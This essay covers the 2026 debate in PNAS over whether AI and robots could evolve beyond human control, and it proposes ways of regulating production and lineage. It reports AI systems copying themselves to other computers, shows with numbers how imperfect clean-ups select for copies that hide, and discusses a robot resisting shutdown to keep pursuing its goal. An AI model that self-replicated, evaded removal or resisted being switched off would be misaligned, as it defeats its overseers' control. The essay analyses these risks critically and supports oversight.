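The dispute reached biologists in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Steels built the Brussels robot ecosystem, Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Szathmáry is known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. In the ecosystem scenario, cheating, parasitism and deception appear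 even in very simple systems.

One of the paper's examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody specifies which traits the programs should have, and parasites that exploit other programs appear. Such parasites don't need to be intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

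Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that domestication is a misleading comparison. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets people stay in charge. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, since a chess program can act only on a chessboard. His example of dogs is stronger, because breeders selected them for obedience. A developer could likewise select for both ability and obedience, but how well that works depends on whether tests can detect disobedience.

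They also disagreed about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify AI systems whose developers publish them openly, and hobbyists, advertisers and criminals then select for their own purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compared it to thousands of medieval farmers breeding crops and dogs without a central plan, and thought that such varied aims make it less likely that all systems will evolve towards one selfish type. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that each new model also adds variation, which natural selection needs. Both points can be right, because breeders with different aims select for different traits, but if they all start to reward the same one, such as holding a user's attention, they will have more variants to choose from.

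PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case as a letter, together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They repeated that breeding can go wrong when breeders judge complex systems only by behaviour, and added that a system's usefulness trades off against people's control over it. They also noted that AI systems have already copied themselves to other computers in experiments, in some cases without explicit instructions. In their view this isn't yet evolution, but it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

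In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that the principle ignores the harm caused by going without a technology, such as the deaths from air pollution after countries avoided nuclear power. He would consider an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supported a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how close such a scenario is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because he and Friederich noted that most computer viruses copy themselves without producing new variants to select.

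### Measuring whether a machine could become a lineage

A regulator can't enforce a distinction between breeding and ecology without a way to tell which one a product belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, proposed assessing five properties of an AI system together with the tools and surroundings it works in. For an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, the answers would be roughly these:

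| Property | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|
| Making copies of itself | No, people run the factories |
| Passing on memories, tools or code | Yes, when its maker reuses the software |
| Producing variation | Mostly through engineers' updates |
| Facing selection | Yes, through sales and ratings |
| Access to its surroundings | Yes, it moves around a home and connects to the internet |

A harmless product can therefore have at least three of the five properties, and counting them would not identify dangerous machines. Rana and Singh ask whether the properties form a complete evolutionary loop, and people at the factory complete the loop for the vacuum cleaner. They would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of every version and its components. They would also forbid systems from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision, and would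 let people revoke any variant.

The letter's thresholds are prohibitions and requirements without numbers, despite its title. Regulators could borrow a measure from epidemiology, the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy produces. Starting from 100 unauthorised copies, an average of 0.5 leads to a total of 100 / (1 − 0.5), or 200. With an average of 1.1, the twentieth round of copying alone adds about 670. For robot bodies the average is now zero, because no robot can have another built without people.

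### Copying a robot takes a factory

If a program and all its copies each copied themselves every hour, there would be 1,024 programs after ten hours, provided they could find enough computers. A robot would multiply much more slowly, even if the law let it keep its earnings. The robot night watchman that made its owner 50 cents an hour would have to work for 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years, to pay for a copy costing 20,000 dollars.

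Money is only one obstacle to robots reproducing without human help. Separate companies make the motors, chips, batteries and sensors, and each of them can refuse an order. Factories are large, use a lot of electricity and employ people who would notice if production started by itself. The Cambridge robot arm that built small robots could only assemble ready-made parts. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Robots are much further from meeting this condition than programs are.

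Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's scenario of a Robotic Park, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a huge walled jungle. The winners get to program the factory's 3-D printers to make their offspring. This would be an ecosystem scenario with physical robots, but people would still have to build the factory, keep it stocked with materials and let the winners use it, and any of those people could end the experiment by stopping deliveries.

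Control over factories doesn't prevent software from spreading among robots that already exist. In 2025, security researchers reported a flaw in several Unitree models that could let one infected robot infect others within Bluetooth range. Such a program would acquire bodies without building any, but only as many as people had already made. It also wouldn't have to be very intelligent to do damage. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving robots, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for physical robots to cause significant harm, especially if many cooperated as ants and wasps do.

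TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* compares AI systems that adapt and reproduce to invasive species. The comparison fails for robots. Rabbits kept multiplying in Australia after people stopped releasing them, but the number of robot mowers in a country falls once shops stop selling them and the old ones wear out. The comparison fits infected software better than it fits the machines that carry it.

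### Should someone control all robot production?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control. They argue that partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the control must be "absolute and complete".

Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and one in a thousand has a variation that helps it hide. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, so the hidden type rises from 0.1 to 4.8 per cent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply again between clean-ups, the hidden type makes up 71 per cent after the second and 99 per cent after the third. Each clean-up deletes a smaller share of the copies than the one before, because more of them are the hidden type.

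This result depends on the survivors reproducing. A robot that escapes a recall because its owner never registered it does not reproduce, so the next recall is no harder. As long as people run the factories, their control over robot bodies can therefore be imperfect without selecting for robots that evade it.

Imperfect rules could still select among firms. If one country restricts robot production and another doesn't, manufacturers that move their factories to the second may win the market. A single world authority would avoid this, but it would have great power over who may build robots, and established companies could use that power to keep out competitors. Armies are also unlikely to submit to such an authority, especially during a war in which they need millions of drones.

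A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Firms could still build what they like, provided that a person approves each production run and no robot can order its own parts or start production. They could also keep the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose, which would show which robots share a faulty program. Most factories already track parts and serial numbers, so the extra cost should be modest.

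Such approval could become a formality. A company might let software track sales, order parts and schedule production, while a manager approves each run with a click. After two years without a mistake, the company might stop requiring the click, as in Hendrycks's example of the advertisements. The robots would still not control their own reproduction, but the people in charge would no longer be choosing the designs either. The rule would therefore have to require that whoever approves a run can see how the design has changed and has the time and authority to refuse it.

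Control over reproduction also doesn't stop designers from building robots to do harm. The makers of attack drones fully control how many they build, and those drones kill people because they were designed to.

### Useful independence and self-interest

The claim that markets favour useful independence, the ability to do an owner's work with less help, is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that they favour self-interest. A self-interested robot would keep itself running or get itself copied even when this harmed its owner or other people. A vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock fits both claims, since charging keeps it running and helps it finish cleaning the floor. The spread of charging docks and wire-free mowers therefore supports only the weaker claim.

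One can tell them apart only in cases where the robot's survival conflicts with its owner's wishes. Armies have ordered huge numbers of attack drones that destroy themselves on their first successful mission. In Wawerla and Vaughan's model, the best rescue robot may be one that never gets back to its charger. Buyers would presumably return a cleaning robot that resisted being switched off. In all three cases, buyers favour the machine that gives up its survival when the work requires it.

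These examples don't show what would happen with more capable machines. Today's vacuum cleaners and drones could hardly pursue their own survival in any sophisticated way, so buyers have had little chance to choose for or against that behavior. Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent goals that programmers give machines. He expects self-preservation to come only from direct programming or very long periods of blind selection.

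Another argument for expecting self-preservation in robots doesn't rely on selection. A robot told to guard a building can't guard it while switched off, so it may have a reason to stay on, whatever its makers intended. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. The comparison with domestication does not refute it, because the argument concerns how a machine pursues a goal, regardless of how its design spread.

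Some products also spread at their users' expense even though the machine has no self-interest. A robot vacuum cleaner that needs its maker's cloud service and dust bags may sell well and cost its owner more than one that works without them. The robot could count as selfish under Hendrycks's definition. Boudry would attribute the selfishness to the company, as he does with cigarettes, which tobacco firms design to be addictive. The owner pays the same either way, but Boudry's description suggests a more practical remedy, because a regulator can fine a company or make it publish what its robots cost to run.
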